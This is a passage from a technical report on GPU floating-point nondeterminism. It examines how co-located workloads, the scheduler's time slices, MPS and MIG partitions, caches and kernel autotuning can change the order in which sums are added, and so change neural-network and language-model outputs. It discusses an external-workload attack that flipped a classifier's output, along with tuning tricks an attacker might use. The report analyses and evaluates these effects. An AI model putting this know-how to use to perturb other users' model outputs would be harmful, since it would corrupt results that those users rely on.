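| Sum alone, compared with sum beside the multiplication | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.67 (mean) |

The order varies considerably even without the multiplication. A tau of 0.66 means that two runs order 17% of the pairs of blocks differently, and a tau of 0.31 means they order roughly 35% differently. Tau is about the same between a run beside the multiplication and a run without it as between two runs without it. This suggests that the multiplication did not scramble the order much further.

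Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that external workloads significantly influence the order and expand the range of possible orders. The range of tau is weak support for this, because its width grows only from 0.39 to 0.41, and chance could produce a difference that small. If they compared runs of the same list, ten runs alone form 45 pairs with each other, but matching each of them with each of ten runs with the multiplication gives 100 pairs, and a larger sample tends to include more extreme values.

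The shape of the distribution is better evidence. The values of tau form one peak without the multiplication and two with it. If the multiplication had no effect, both distributions should have the same shape, apart from chance. The second peak may have appeared because the multiplication overlapped with the sum in some runs but not in others. A million double-precision numbers take up 8 megabytes, which the GPU can read in about 3 microseconds at the memory speed Schieffer and colleagues measured on the same type of chip. With such a short sum, small differences in launch time could decide whether the two overlap.

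Still, the paper reports no significance test, and each condition had only ten runs. The comparisons are also not independent. Each run with the multiplication appears in at least ten of them, so a few unusual runs could create a second peak.

On the V100, an older GPU, both distributions were narrower than on the GH200. The distribution with the multiplication again had several peaks, in a more complicated pattern. A workload's effect therefore seems to depend on the type of GPU, which fits the finding that the best matrix size for the attack differed between GPU families.

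### Whether reordering on this scale explains the attack

The change in average similarity between orders looks far too small to explain an attack that flipped the linear classifier's output in more than 80% of runs.

However, Kendall's tau is a poor guide to rounding error. In the linear classifier, the rounding depends heavily on when the one large product is added. If this product moves from first to last among 1,000 products and the others keep their order, only 999 of the 499,500 pairs change order, so tau falls only from 1 to 0.996, but the rounding could change substantially. Conversely, if many blocks with equal partial sums swap places, tau falls but the total stays the same.

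The attack also used a background workload whose matrix size was chosen for its harmful effect, while the ordering experiment did not search for a harmful size. An average workload could have little effect on the order even if a few carefully chosen ones have a large effect. Shanmugavelu and colleagues show that the classifier's totals shifted towards positive values under the tuned workload, which is more direct evidence of a biased sum than tau is, but they did not record the order of additions during the attack. The ordering experiment is therefore compatible with the attack but does not explain its high success rate.

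### Partition sizes and power caps

The researchers repeated the comparison in six MIG configurations of the GH200. Tau was higher and varied less in partitions with fewer SMs. This makes sense, because fewer SMs can run fewer blocks at once, so the blocks have less opportunity to overtake one another and runs look more alike. The paper doesn't list the six configurations in its text, but Schieffer and colleagues list six partition sizes for this type of chip, from 16 to 132 SMs.

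None of these tests placed the neighbour in a different partition. The multiplication ran in another stream of the same program, and each MIG partition appears to a program as a separate GPU, so the sum and the multiplication must have shared a partition. Shanmugavelu and colleagues describe the result as especially relevant to virtualised clouds, where customers rent partitions, but they measured the effect of a partition's size together with a neighbour inside it. Whether a customer in one partition can change the order of additions in another remains untested.

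Schieffer and colleagues report that the MIG configuration can't change while GPU programs are running, so a customer also can't resize someone else's partition during a computation. Other sharing systems adjust resources during a run. *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026) warns that if a system changes the physical resources an operation uses without preserving its results, the output may depend on what unrelated users are doing.

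The last ordering test used power caps, which limit how much power the GPU can draw and so lower its clock speed. A neighbouring workload has a similar effect when it pushes the card to its power limit. Shanmugavelu and colleagues thought a cap might change the order by slowing the threads and increasing competition for resources, but they found no significant difference in the distributions of tau, with or without the multiplication.

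This result makes clock speed an unlikely way for a neighbour to change the order, but doesn't rule it out. A steady cap slows all the SMs together, so it may leave their relative progress much the same. But when a neighbour pushes the card over its limit, the clock speed can rise and fall repeatedly. In one test by Schieffer and colleagues, a demanding program running alone reduced the clock speed by about 8%, from 1,980 to 1,815 megahertz. Nobody seems to have recorded the order of additions during such changes.

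### How the scheduler divides time between processes

Under default time slicing, separate processes take turns, whereas the two streams in the ordering experiment could overlap. *Berth* (Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for running urgent and background jobs on the same GPU, describes when the scheduler switches processes. The current process keeps the GPU until it runs out of work or its time slice ends. If another process has work waiting when the slice ends, the GPU interrupts the running kernel and switches.

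NVIDIA has not fully disclosed how long a slice lasts, so Kim and colleagues measured it. They ran an empty loop in a single-threaded kernel beside a matrix multiplication whose kernels each take about 1.8 milliseconds. The loop hardly competes for memory or arithmetic circuits. They gradually made it longer and compared its running time with the time it took alone.

On an RTX 3080, loops shorter than about 2.1 milliseconds took no longer than usual. Beyond that point, the measured time jumped by about 2 milliseconds because the loop had used up its slice and had to wait for one multiplication kernel, with about 0.2 milliseconds of overhead. The time jumped again when the loop lasted about 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 milliseconds, as it needed more slices. Kim and colleagues conclude that a slice lasts at most about 2.0 milliseconds, and found the same limit on two other consumer GPUs, one older and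 one newer.

Khodabandehlou and colleagues traced this limit to a setting in NVIDIA's driver, which gives each context a time slice of 2.048 milliseconds. They also tested the scheduler on an A100, a data-centre GPU, by launching a tiny kernel while another process ran multiplications lasting 61 milliseconds each. The tiny kernel took about 0.05 milliseconds alone, and typically 0.27 milliseconds with the other process running. It never took more than 2.26 milliseconds, so the scheduler must have interrupted the long multiplications. That maximum is roughly one time slice plus the 0.2 milliseconds a switch takes.

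An administrator can choose among four presets for slice length, which apply to the whole GPU. Under the longest preset, the tiny kernel sometimes waited 43 milliseconds. *GCAPS* (2024), a study of GPU scheduling for programs with deadlines, found no interface that lets users set the length. Khodabandehlou and colleagues set it by intercepting the driver's own request and changing the value, which requires no special privileges. They use this method to shorten the background job's slices to 500 microseconds. An attacker could presumably do the same to control the length of their own program's slices, but there is no evidence on whether this would change another program's sums.

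When Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with MPS switched on, the jumps disappeared, because MPS clients share one context and don't take turns. The jumps remained when the other program was a graphics program using OpenGL. MPS supports only CUDA programs, so the graphics program kept its own context and still took turns with the MPS clients. A model running under MPS can therefore run at the same time as other MPS clients but still take turns with programs outside MPS.

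### The gap between same-process and separate-process tests

The ordering experiment covers only one of the ways in which a model can share a GPU with another workload.

| Where the other workload runs | Can its kernels overlap with the model's? | Published measurement of the order of additions |
|---|---|---|
| Another stream of the same program | Yes | GH200 and V100 |
| Separate process, time slicing | No | None known |
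| Separate process, MPS | Yes | None known |
| Separate process, another MIG partition | Yes, on separate SMs | None known |

The same-process test is probably a reasonable stand-in for MPS, where kernels also share the SMs and the memory system. It is much weaker evidence about time slicing, which the attack may have used.

Overlapping streams don't always change a model's output either. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists concurrent CUDA streams among the settings that left model outputs unchanged. That result is expected if the kernels contained no atomic additions.

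### What a process can change while it waits its turn

A separate process can still affect the conditions under which a model's kernels run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists several conditions that influence which warp reaches an atomic addition first, including delays in fetching data, cache contents, clock speed and the order in which the memory system handles requests. Under time slicing, a neighbour could alter these by interrupting a kernel, replacing the data in the caches or making the GPU lower its clock speed. Only the effect of clock speed on the order of additions has been tested directly, in the power-cap test.

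The GPU can interrupt a kernel in the middle of a sum. *Towards Fully-fledged GPU Multitasking via Proactive Memory Scheduling* (2025) describes how the GPU signals its compute units to stop and a software routine saves their state to the GPU's memory. Another process's kernel then runs, and the first kernel later continues from its saved state. No additions are lost, but the threads may progress at different rates after the restart, so the remaining blocks could reach the running total in a different order. This is an inference from the mechanism, and no published test seems to have checked it.

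Even if interruptions reorder additions, they are unlikely to explain the attack on the linear classifier. Adding 1,000 numbers should take a GPU only a few microseconds. If each sum takes 10 microseconds, about 200 fit into one time slice, and the end of the slice can interrupt at most one. Interruptions would then affect at most about 0.5% of runs, but the attack succeeded in more than 80%.

Interruptions matter more for longer computations. One inference of the two-layer graph network took about as long as a time slice, so the ten-layer network in the attack may well have needed several. But to produce the same wrong answer in 75% of runs, the interruptions would have to come at a harmful point in most runs.

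A neighbour could more plausibly change the order of operations through the caches, which it can affect without interrupting a kernel. Khodabandehlou and colleagues found that ResNet-50, an image classifier, kept the GPU busy for only 68% of the 5.3 milliseconds it needed to process a small batch of images. A neighbour with work waiting can use the GPU in the gaps between kernels. When the classifier's next kernel starts, the data it needs may no longer be in the cache, and some blocks may wait longer for memory than others. This could happen before every inference, so it could in principle affect most runs.

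Some evidence suggests that a program loses its cached data when the GPU switches to another program. According to *GCAPS*, clearing the caches is one of the main sources of overhead in a switch. In one of Khodabandehlou and colleagues' tests, a training job had the GPU for 57% of the time but ran at only 54–56% of its normal speed, which they attribute to refilling the caches. These findings concern speed, and no one appears to have tested whether refilling the caches changes the order of atomic additions.

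The cache explanation also fits poorly with how the attack depends on matrix size. If every switch clears the caches, the size of the neighbour's matrices shouldn't matter much. If the old data stays until the neighbour replaces it, size should matter only until the matrices fill the cache. A double-precision matrix with 10,000 rows and columns takes up 800 megabytes, far more than the L2 cache can hold, so the larger matrices in the search should all have had a similar effect. Shanmugavelu and colleagues instead found that the best size varied erratically from input to input. This suggests that cache contents alone don't explain the result, though it isn't decisive, because matrix size also affects how long the neighbour runs and how much power it draws.

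A neighbour can also occupy memory without computing anything. *Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (2026) tests this on a neural operator, a network trained to approximate the behaviour of a physical system. While a separate process held 14.8 gibibytes of GPU memory, the researchers started a new copy of the network and gave it the same input as before. The output matched the earlier one in every byte. This is one of the few published tests with a separate process, but it doesn't show what happens when the neighbour is also running kernels.

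## Language-model inference beside other workloads: repeat runs that match

The graph networks in the external workload attack were vulnerable because their sums use atomic additions. Language models mostly don't use them, and when researchers repeat a language-model computation under fixed conditions, the results nearly always match bit for bit. This is the strongest evidence that another workload can't usually change a language model's output by disturbing its timing. However, no published test seems to have run a known load on the GPU in a separate process, so this conclusion depends as much on how the kernels work as on the measurements.

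### The argument from the code

Thinking Machines argues that concurrency alone doesn't change a language model's result, because the order of additions can differ between runs only where the code allows it. A standard pass through a language model, it says, contains no atomic additions.

On a GPU that works correctly and runs bug-free code, the first premise is close to true by definition. Cankaya describes how hardware and software set the order of additions in a matrix multiplication. The smallest pieces go to tensor cores, circuits that multiply and add small blocks of numbers in one instruction. The chip's wiring fixes their order of addition. On an A100, for example, the circuit adds eight products to a running total, and one instruction chains two such steps to cover 16 products. Above that level, software determines the order of the instructions and how their results combine. It normally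 bases this on the matrix shapes, the number format and the library version, not on how busy the GPU is.

The claim that a forward pass has no atomic additions is about current software, so it could be wrong for a particular model. Thinking Machines writes in one place that all the kernels in a language model's forward pass are deterministic, and in another that there is "usually not a single atomic add present". Cankaya's results, described below, support only the second, weaker claim.

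Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also state in *LLM-42* that the kernels in a language model's forward pass don't use atomic reductions. They don't test this separately, but their system for repeatable inference depends on it. The system generates tokens quickly, recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, and keeps only those that match. If the recomputation varied from run to run, the system couldn't guarantee the same text each time.

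The multiplication that Thinking Machines repeated 1,000 times fits the argument. The matrices had 2,048 rows and columns, so each run produced about 4.2 million sums of 2,048 products each. If the kernel used 128-by-128 tiles, it needed 256 blocks, more than an H100 can run at once with one block per SM. Some blocks would then have had to wait for a free SM, and the order in which they finished probably varied between runs, but every sum was the same in all 1,000 runs.

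The argument covers only timing. It assumes that the same kernels run with the same configuration and batch size, so it doesn't apply if a neighbour changes any of those.

### Repeated runs of whole models

Cankaya tested whole models with vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running language models. Cankaya used the standard version of each, without enabling any settings that force repeatable results.

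In the test with the most detailed results, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct processed a 1,134-token prompt ten times on each of seven types of NVIDIA GPU. Cankaya compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. They were identical across the ten repeats on every GPU, at each of three batch sizes. The comparison could detect rounding differences, because it gave distances of 0.45 to 0.58 between GPUs with different tensor-core arithmetic.

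Each run involves trillions of additions, so even in ten repeats, a regularly used kernel that added numbers in the order they arrived would have had many chances to produce a difference.

Other tests used longer prompts, typically 10,000 tokens, and covered Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models in 4-bit to 16-bit number formats. Some compared log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. When comparing text generation under different conditions, Cankaya fed every run the same tokens, regardless of what the model would have chosen, so that the later numbers stayed comparable.

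Apart from some quantised models, repeat runs gave bitwise identical results as long as the GPU type, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size stayed the same. This also held for several mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Cankaya ran these models across several GPUs with about 120,000 tokens of context, so the repeats also covered sums that combine results from different GPUs.

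Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) report a larger test in *EigenAI*. Their company, Eigen Labs, offers a service in which anyone can challenge a model's answer by having others recompute it. An operator can lose money if its answer differs from the recomputed one by even a byte, so the company has a strong reason to remove every source of variation. The researchers ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines and computed a digital fingerprint of each run's prompt, scores and tokens. All fingerprints matched across 10,000 runs. If runs deviate independently at a constant rate, that rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000.

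This result applies to a specially prepared system. Alves and colleagues used their own fixed-order kernels, banned floating-point atomic additions and kept the software versions fixed. They found some variation during testing, but traced it to faulty memory and dealt with it by turning on error correction.

Thinking Machines also tested a language-model server, using kernels that remove the effect of batch size. It generated 1,000 completions of the same prompt, each 1,000 tokens long, and all were identical. This suggests that nothing else on the server changed the text, although comparing tokens can miss small differences in the scores the model computes for them.

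None of the reports on these tests mentions deliberately running another program alongside the model. Cankaya rented GPUs from RunPod and Vast.ai, so other customers may have been using the same host machines, but the paper doesn't record whether they were.

### Predicting every bit without a GPU

Repeated runs can match because some condition stayed the same, such as an otherwise idle GPU. Cankaya provides a different kind of evidence with an emulator, a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the numbers a GPU will produce. The emulator copies the rounding inside the tensor cores, the order in which each kernel adds its products, and the GPU's approximations of functions such as square roots. It has no information about timing, cache contents or other programs.

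In one test on an A100, the emulator reproduced the feed-forward part of one layer of Qwen3-4B for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, and all of the roughly 370 million intermediate numbers matched the GPU's. For the more complicated attention part, it matched all 71 million numbers at 4,000 tokens. Cankaya also emulated the whole model on inputs of 32 and 250 tokens and again found no differences.

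In one case, on an H100 with a 100-token prompt, the emulator computed 37.9% of the numbers in one matrix multiplication incorrectly. NVIDIA's library had chosen a proprietary kernel, and Cankaya had not worked out the order in which it adds numbers. Cankaya describes this kernel as deterministic too, so the failure did not come from the order changing between runs.

The emulator's success is good evidence that these kernels add in a fixed order. If a sum depended on which block arrived first, the emulator, which has no information about arrival times, should sometimes predict it wrongly. The GPU results used for comparison were not recorded under a deliberate load either, but if the order is fixed, a load has no obvious way to change it.

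### The test with concurrent streams

Cankaya's closest test to a neighbouring workload used concurrent CUDA streams, and the outputs didn't change. The summary of Cankaya's December 2025 post, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, doesn't specify what ran in the other streams or how heavily it loaded the GPU, and the 2026 paper doesn't report the test. The result is hard to weigh without those details, because a stream that does almost nothing would be a much weaker test than one that competes for every SM.

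The streams belonged to one program, so the test also doesn't cover a separate process or another customer in a different MIG partition, though the argument from the code does.

Other streams in the same program can change a result even without atomic additions. According to NVIDIA's *CUBLAS Library*, the manual for its standard matrix library, cuBLAS routines give bitwise identical results on every run with the same library version, GPU architecture and number of SMs. This guarantee doesn't hold when several streams are active at once, because the library may then use different implementations. The implementation can depend on a routine's workspace, the memory it uses for intermediate results. This workspace can vary between runs when parallel streams share one cuBLAS handle (the object through which a program calls the library).

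This matters for a server that runs two models in different streams of one process, but probably not for a neighbour in another process. Each process has its own context and needs its own handle, so the neighbour doesn't use the model's workspace. NVIDIA lists several ways to restore repeatability within a process, such as giving each stream its own handle or workspace, or setting an environment variable that uses about 24 mebibytes of extra GPU memory.

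### Quantised models that do not repeat

Cankaya found that some quantised models gave different results when nothing in the set-up had changed. Quantisation stores a model's weights as small integers to save memory. In the INT4 format, each stored weight can take only 16 values. A kernel converts the weights back to floating-point numbers during computation.

Cankaya ran the same Qwen3-8B model, quantised with a method called GPTQ, on two kernels, and the results clearly show that the kernel caused the differences between runs. With vLLM's marlin kernel, repeated runs matched exactly. With marlin switched off, vLLM used the exllama kernel, and the log-probabilities differed from run to run, both when the model processed the prompt and when it generated text. Repeated runs also matched exactly for a version of the model quantised with another method, AWQ.

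The variation probably arises when the exllama kernel combines partial sums, which are floating-point numbers even though the stored weights are integers. The kernel's source code contains atomic additions, and the lines that Cankaya quotes, from a file for quantised matrix multiplication, add results to the kernel's output. Cankaya attributes the variation to converting the weights, but the conversion handles each weight separately and shouldn't depend on order.

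Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large mixture-of-experts model, also gave different results across repeat runs. Cankaya traced this to its INT4 conversion as well, but doesn't report making the model repeatable by changing the kernel, so the evidence is less direct than for Qwen3-8B. Cankaya calls Kimi-K2-Thinking the only non-deterministic model in the tests, presumably leaving out Qwen3-8B because it varied only with marlin switched off.

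These are the language models that a neighbour could most plausibly influence, because exllama adds values in the order they arrive, as the graph networks did. The results already vary without a known neighbour. A neighbour might make some orders more common or produce new ones, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The resulting changes are probably small. Cankaya compared runs on an A100 with runs on an H100 and found that also switching marlin on or off added no detectable difference beyond that from the change of GPU. If the variation between exllama runs is of a similar size, it would change a token only when the top two candidates are nearly tied. Cankaya reports differences in log-probabilities but doesn't say whether any token changed.

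### Which operations are exposed

An operation is exposed if the order in which its parts arrive can change its result. For this to happen, the kernel must add at least three floating-point numbers to the same place in the order they arrive.

Whether other workloads can affect the result of a matrix multiplication depends on the order in which it adds numbers. When a model generates one token at a time for a few users, the output matrix is small and gives work to only a few SMs. Split-K keeps more of them busy by dividing each long sum between several blocks. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes the classic version, which merges the parts with atomic additions. Their order can vary, so other workloads can affect the result unless split-K merges the parts in a fixed order instead. NVIDIA's guarantee for cuBLAS implies that its standard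 multiplication uses a fixed order, whether or not it splits the sums.

| Operation | Where it occurs | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter sums, with several values added to one position | Graph networks | Yes, by default |
| GPTQ multiplication with the exllama kernel | Some quantised language models | Yes |
| Split-K multiplication merged by atomic additions | Some matrix-multiplication kernels | Yes, with three or more parts |
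| cuBLAS routines such as symv in "atomics mode" | Products of a symmetric matrix and a vector | Yes, but the mode is optional |
| Attention, backward pass | Training only | Yes, in some common versions |
| Standard cuBLAS multiplication in a single stream | Most neural networks | No |
| GPTQ multiplication with the marlin kernel | Quantised language models | No |
| Attention and normalisation, forward pass | Language models | No, in standard versions |
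| Adding up expert outputs in Hugging Face's Qwen3 code | Mixture-of-experts models | No |

An operation's name isn't always enough to tell whether it is exposed. PyTorch's index_add, for example, adds values to chosen positions in a table. In their 2024 tests, Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that its results varied, but in their attack experiments they used a deterministic version of it as the fixed-order control.

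Hugging Face's code for Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models also uses index_add, and Cankaya explains why it is safe there. The code runs the experts (the model's subnetworks) in a fixed order and adds each one's output to the totals for the tokens it processed. A token appears at most once in each call, so no two additions within a call update the same position. If a token goes to experts 3, 8 and 20, the code always adds their outputs in that order, even if a neighbouring workload delays expert 8.

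An operator can look for exposed operations by repeating a computation and comparing the raw scores bit for bit. Comparing only the final answers is much less sensitive. For example, the graph networks in the attack study gave no extra wrong answers on average in ordinary runs, but a few runs would probably have shown differences in the scores.

### Fixed-order sums and their cost

The usual remedy is to add the partial sums in a fixed order. *Accelerating the Mitigation* does this for split-K, with the number of partial sums determined only by the length of the full sum. Storing the partial sums and adding them in a second kernel takes some extra memory and another kernel launch.

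Thinking Machines mentions an alternative, a semaphore, which makes each block wait its turn before adding to the total. If a neighbouring workload delays one block, the later blocks are delayed too, but the total stays the same.

How much repeatability slows a computation depends on the operation. In 2024, Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that inference with a two-layer graph network took about 80% longer with a fixed order. Alves and colleagues report that their deterministic matrix-multiplication kernels reach 95 to 98% of the speed of cuBLAS on H100-generation GPUs. That 2 to 5% gap doesn't cleanly measure the slowdown from avoiding atomic additions, because standard cuBLAS multiplication is already repeatable in a single stream. For Qwen3-8B, the remedy is to use marlin instead of exllama, but Cankaya doesn't compare their speeds.

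NVIDIA's CUB library offers a third, strictest level of determinism for summing a whole list, besides the optional atomic version and the default fixed tree. This level also gives the same result on different GPUs, but on an H200 it increases the running time for large problems by 20 to 30%.

The strictest level groups numbers by size before adding them, using three ranges by default. In a simplified version with two ranges, the earlier example of 1230, 4 and 4 would have 1230 in one group and both fours in the other. The fours add up to 8, and adding the two groups gives 1238, which rounds to 1240 at three significant digits, whatever order the numbers arrived in.

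The default level already stops a neighbour from changing a sum by delaying some of the sum's blocks. The strictest level has to give the same result on GPUs of different sizes, so it would presumably also help if a neighbour caused the program to use a different number of blocks. NVIDIA offers this choice of levels only for reductions so far, so it doesn't cover the scatter sums in graph networks.

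## Numerical routines chosen by a speed test or by the resources that are free

A kernel that adds in a fixed order gives the same result every time, but only while the software keeps using that kernel. Many programs choose kernels by autotuning, where they time several implementations of an operation on the GPU and keep the fastest. A neighbouring workload can slow some implementations more than others and so change which one is chosen. A different implementation may add in a different order and round differently, so the output can change even if no kernel uses atomic additions.

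NVIDIA's documentation lists other GPU work as a source of noise in these timings, and several groups have measured different outputs when different routines won the speed test. But it seems nobody has published an experiment that ran a known workload on the same GPU during the speed test and then checked the model's output.

### How a neighbour can reverse a ranking

Convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, slides a small table of weights over the input and adds up the products at each position. Software can compute it in several ways that would give the same result if there were no rounding. GEMM (general matrix multiplication) methods rearrange the input so that one matrix multiplication does all the sums. Winograd's method first adds and subtracts some of the inputs, which reduces the number of multiplications but adds rounding steps.

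The three-digit decimal format gives another example, with weights 1, 1 and 1 and inputs 1.15, 4.69 and 7.89. The exact answer is 13.73.

- Adding directly: 1.15 + 4.69 = 5.84, and 5.84 + 7.89 = 13.73, which rounds to 13.7.
- Winograd's method makes three products: (1.15 − 7.89) × 1 = −6.74, then (4.69 + 7.89) × 1.5, where the bracket rounds to 12.6 and the product is 18.9, and finally (7.89 − 4.69) × 0.5 = 1.60. Adding the first two gives 12.16, which rounds to 12.2, and adding the third gives 13.8.

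The last two products are used again for the next position, so two outputs take four multiplications instead of six. Both methods are repeatable, but one always gives 13.7 and the other 13.8.

Suppose a program times both methods for one layer when it starts. The timings below are invented and, for simplicity, assume that arithmetic and memory traffic don't overlap. The Winograd version writes its intermediate numbers to memory, so it depends more on memory speed. On the busy GPU, another workload takes a quarter of the memory bandwidth, so memory traffic takes a third longer.

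| Algorithm | Arithmetic | Memory traffic, quiet GPU | Total, quiet GPU | Total, busy GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 0.20 ms | 0.30 ms | 0.50 ms | 0.60 ms |
| GEMM | 0.42 ms | 0.10 ms | 0.52 ms | 0.55 ms |

On the quiet GPU the program picks Winograd, and on the busy one it picks GEMM. If the neighbour stops a minute later, the program still uses GEMM until it tunes again. The neighbour therefore only has to be active during the speed test, whereas with atomic additions it has to be active during the inference. Repeating an inference 1,000 times in one session won't reveal the problem, because all 1,000 runs use the same routine. To detect it, the operator would have to restart the program and tune again between runs.

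A neighbour's effect on the timings depends on how the processes share the GPU. The example fits MPS. Under time slicing, a slice can instead end partway through a measurement. If slices last 2.048 milliseconds and the tuner keeps the GPU busy, this should happen in about a quarter of 0.5-millisecond measurements. The measured time then includes the neighbour's slice, so the candidate can look about five times slower than it is. If the program times each candidate only once, it will probably choose a different one.

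MIG prevents both kinds of disturbance, but a neighbour that pushes the card over its power limit can still lower the clock speed for every partition. NVIDIA's *Hardware/Software Environment for Performance Measurements* warns that such throttling makes the choice of kernels less repeatable. A customer in another partition could therefore in principle influence the speed test, although nobody seems to have tried it.

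### Six algorithm sequences on one GPU

The most detailed measurements of this effect come from Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. They ran image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations, some on their own premises and others rented from Google and Amazon. All used TensorFlow 2.5.0, a version of Google's neural-network framework. Eleven had GPUs, and 39 of the 99 outputs computed on those GPUs varied between runs on the same machine.

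TensorFlow ran its speed tests just before the first inference. It filled a buffer with random data of the right size and timed every supported algorithm for each convolution. To save time, it ran each algorithm only once, so a single delay could change which one it selected.

The researchers ran ResNet18, a common image classifier, 33 times on one NVIDIA P100 with the same input, starting a new session each time. They recorded which algorithm each layer used. The 33 runs used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs. In some of the early layers, three different approaches each won the speed test in at least one run.

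There were fewer outputs than sequences because selecting a different routine doesn't always change the rounding. For instance, two of the GEMM variants differ only in whether they store the rearranged input in memory or compute it as they go, and they give identical results. On another GPU, an RTX 2070, two different sequences produced the same output.

When Schlögl and colleagues controlled for the influences they had found, every output was repeatable. They therefore rule out differences in arrival order as the cause, which distinguishes their result from the external workload attack.

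They list "bus contention and parallel load" among the uncontrollable conditions that could affect the choice of routine, but they didn't test either. They give as a limitation that they kept the concurrent load on the system constant, though on the rented machines they could hardly have controlled what other customers were doing on the same host. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary timing noise was enough to change this software's outputs. Heavy use by another customer would add to that noise, but we can't tell from the results by how much. The researchers also found that the same GPU could follow different sequences in a different host machine, so something outside the GPU does affect the speed test.

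The differences rarely changed the label of a natural input. In earlier work, the researchers changed labels by searching for synthetic inputs that lie between a model's decision boundaries on different machines. An attacker would need similar inputs here.

### Speed tests in current software

TensorFlow 2.5 is old, but developers still use speed tests. The best-documented case is TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for turning a trained model into a fast program, called an engine, for a particular type of GPU. To build an engine, TensorRT times the available kernels for each layer on the GPU and keeps the fastest.

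NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* lists "other work running on the GPU" and changes in clock speed as sources of timing noise, and states that this noise can lead successive builds to select different kernels. This is the closest any vendor comes to documenting that another workload can change a model's arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* states that different builds of the same model typically don't give bit-identical results.

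TensorRT measures the speed of candidate routines more carefully than TensorFlow 2.5 did. By default, it runs each candidate at least four times and averages the timings, as NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance* explains, and users can raise that number. More repetitions average out brief disturbances, but they help much less if another workload competes for memory throughout the build, because it slows the memory-intensive candidates in every run.

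An older version of NVIDIA's developer guide warned that running the builder alongside other GPU work could lead to poor optimisation. A user quotes this warning in *TensorRT Builder timing cache*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The user's application ran several models in different threads and occasionally had to build an engine for a new one, so the builder would often share the GPU with ongoing inference. NVIDIA again advised against building alongside other workloads, because it is hard to tell how busy the GPU and its memory are while the builder times a candidate. It agreed that building in the program's default stream might help, though nobody at NVIDIA had tried it. Using the default stream can make the program's other streams wait, but it wouldn't hold back a different process.

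The advice concerns speed, not accuracy, and NVIDIA gives nearly opposite advice for an engine that will share its GPU later. It suggests using MPS to limit the builder to a share of the GPU, such as 50%, so that the builder picks kernels suited to the conditions they will run under. The operator chooses this limit, so it needn't make the output unpredictable, but an engine built for half the GPU may round differently from one built for all of it.

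Once the engine is built, its choices are fixed. NVIDIA says the engine then gives the same output for the same input in the same environment, except in layers that generate random numbers and in scatter layers that write several values to the same position, where an arbitrary one is kept. A neighbouring workload could plausibly affect which write comes last, and the value kept could differ from the others by any amount, not just by rounding. Models that never write twice to the same position avoid this problem.

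An operator usually builds an engine once and runs it many times, so a neighbour has little time to influence the build. For security reasons, NVIDIA advises companies that serve several customers to build engines on a trusted machine and ship them to the servers. This also keeps customers' workloads away from the speed test.

Programs that tune whenever they start are more exposed. vLLM, one of the servers that Cankaya tested, can do this for FlashInfer, a library of language-model kernels. According to FlashInfer's *Autotuning*, the tuner covers matrix multiplications and mixture-of-experts operations, and times every candidate for a given shape. vLLM's *kernel warmup* says that a model spread over several GPUs tunes on only one of them and sends the choices to the rest. The GPUs then all use the same choices, but another workload on the GPU that tunes could affect those choices.

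XLA, a compiler for JAX and TensorFlow, also times candidate routines on the GPU as it compiles a model. OpenXLA, the project that maintains XLA, says that compiling the same model twice can produce programs with slightly different results. It lists overheating, changes in clock speed and the host's scheduling as examples of what can disturb the timings. Another workload on the host's CPU could affect that scheduling without using the GPU.

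Free memory can also determine which routine is chosen. TensorRT needs temporary memory to time candidate routines and skips any that need more than the limit allows. If memory runs out during tuning, FlashInfer can use a default kernel instead, as a server's output shows in *Getting flashinfer.jit*, a thread on vLLM's forum. According to an automated reply in the thread, the server will keep working, possibly more slowly. The users' own settings may well have caused that shortage, but under time slicing or MPS, another workload could also cause one by holding enough memory, even if it computes nothing.

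### How often a different winner changes the result

For matrix multiplication, switching to a different routine often doesn't change the output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* tests this with a tuner that picks the fastest of 72 candidates, which combine 18 tile layouts with splitting the long sums into one, two, four or eight parts. The researchers ran it on nine matrix shapes, eight of them from real language models. When they repeated the search three times on one A100, the fastest candidate changed for one of the nine shapes. They didn't vary the load, so near-ties and measurement noise explain the change.

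For the shapes that occur when a model generates text, the 72 candidates produced only four distinct outputs. The result depended on the number of parts and hardly at all on the layout of the tiles. A neighbour that causes the tuner to select a different number of parts will therefore very likely change the output, but if only the layout changes, every bit stays the same. In a separate test with one, two, four, eight and sixteen parts, each number gave a different result on all six shapes tested.

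These figures come from kernels that the researchers had restricted to fixed-order sums and standard 32-bit arithmetic. A tuner with a wider choice could do more damage. In the same tests, the fixed-order way of merging partial sums was only about 4% faster than the atomic way at the median, so a tuner that offers both could pick either one, depending on small disturbances. If it picked the atomic version, the model would no longer be repeatable. In 15 of 18 combinations of shape and GPU, 50 runs of the atomic version gave 50 different results. A neighbour present only during tuning could therefore expose a model to timing effects in every later run. This is a deduction, and no one appears to have observed it.

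Cankaya reports that major updates to kernel libraries shifted a language model's hidden states by 1 to 5% of their magnitude, while minor firmware differences changed nothing. A library update can replace many kernels at once, so a speed test that selects one different kernel would probably have a smaller effect.

### Tests that force a different choice

The effect can be tested without a neighbouring workload by making the tuner choose at random, as the blogger drisspg (2025) did with PyTorch's autotuner. The test script had given repeatable results, but its gradients differed between runs after drisspg switched on an option that selects a random candidate. This shows that results can depend on the tuner's choice even when repeated runs agree. Gradients matter only in training, so the test leaves open whether inference outputs would change.

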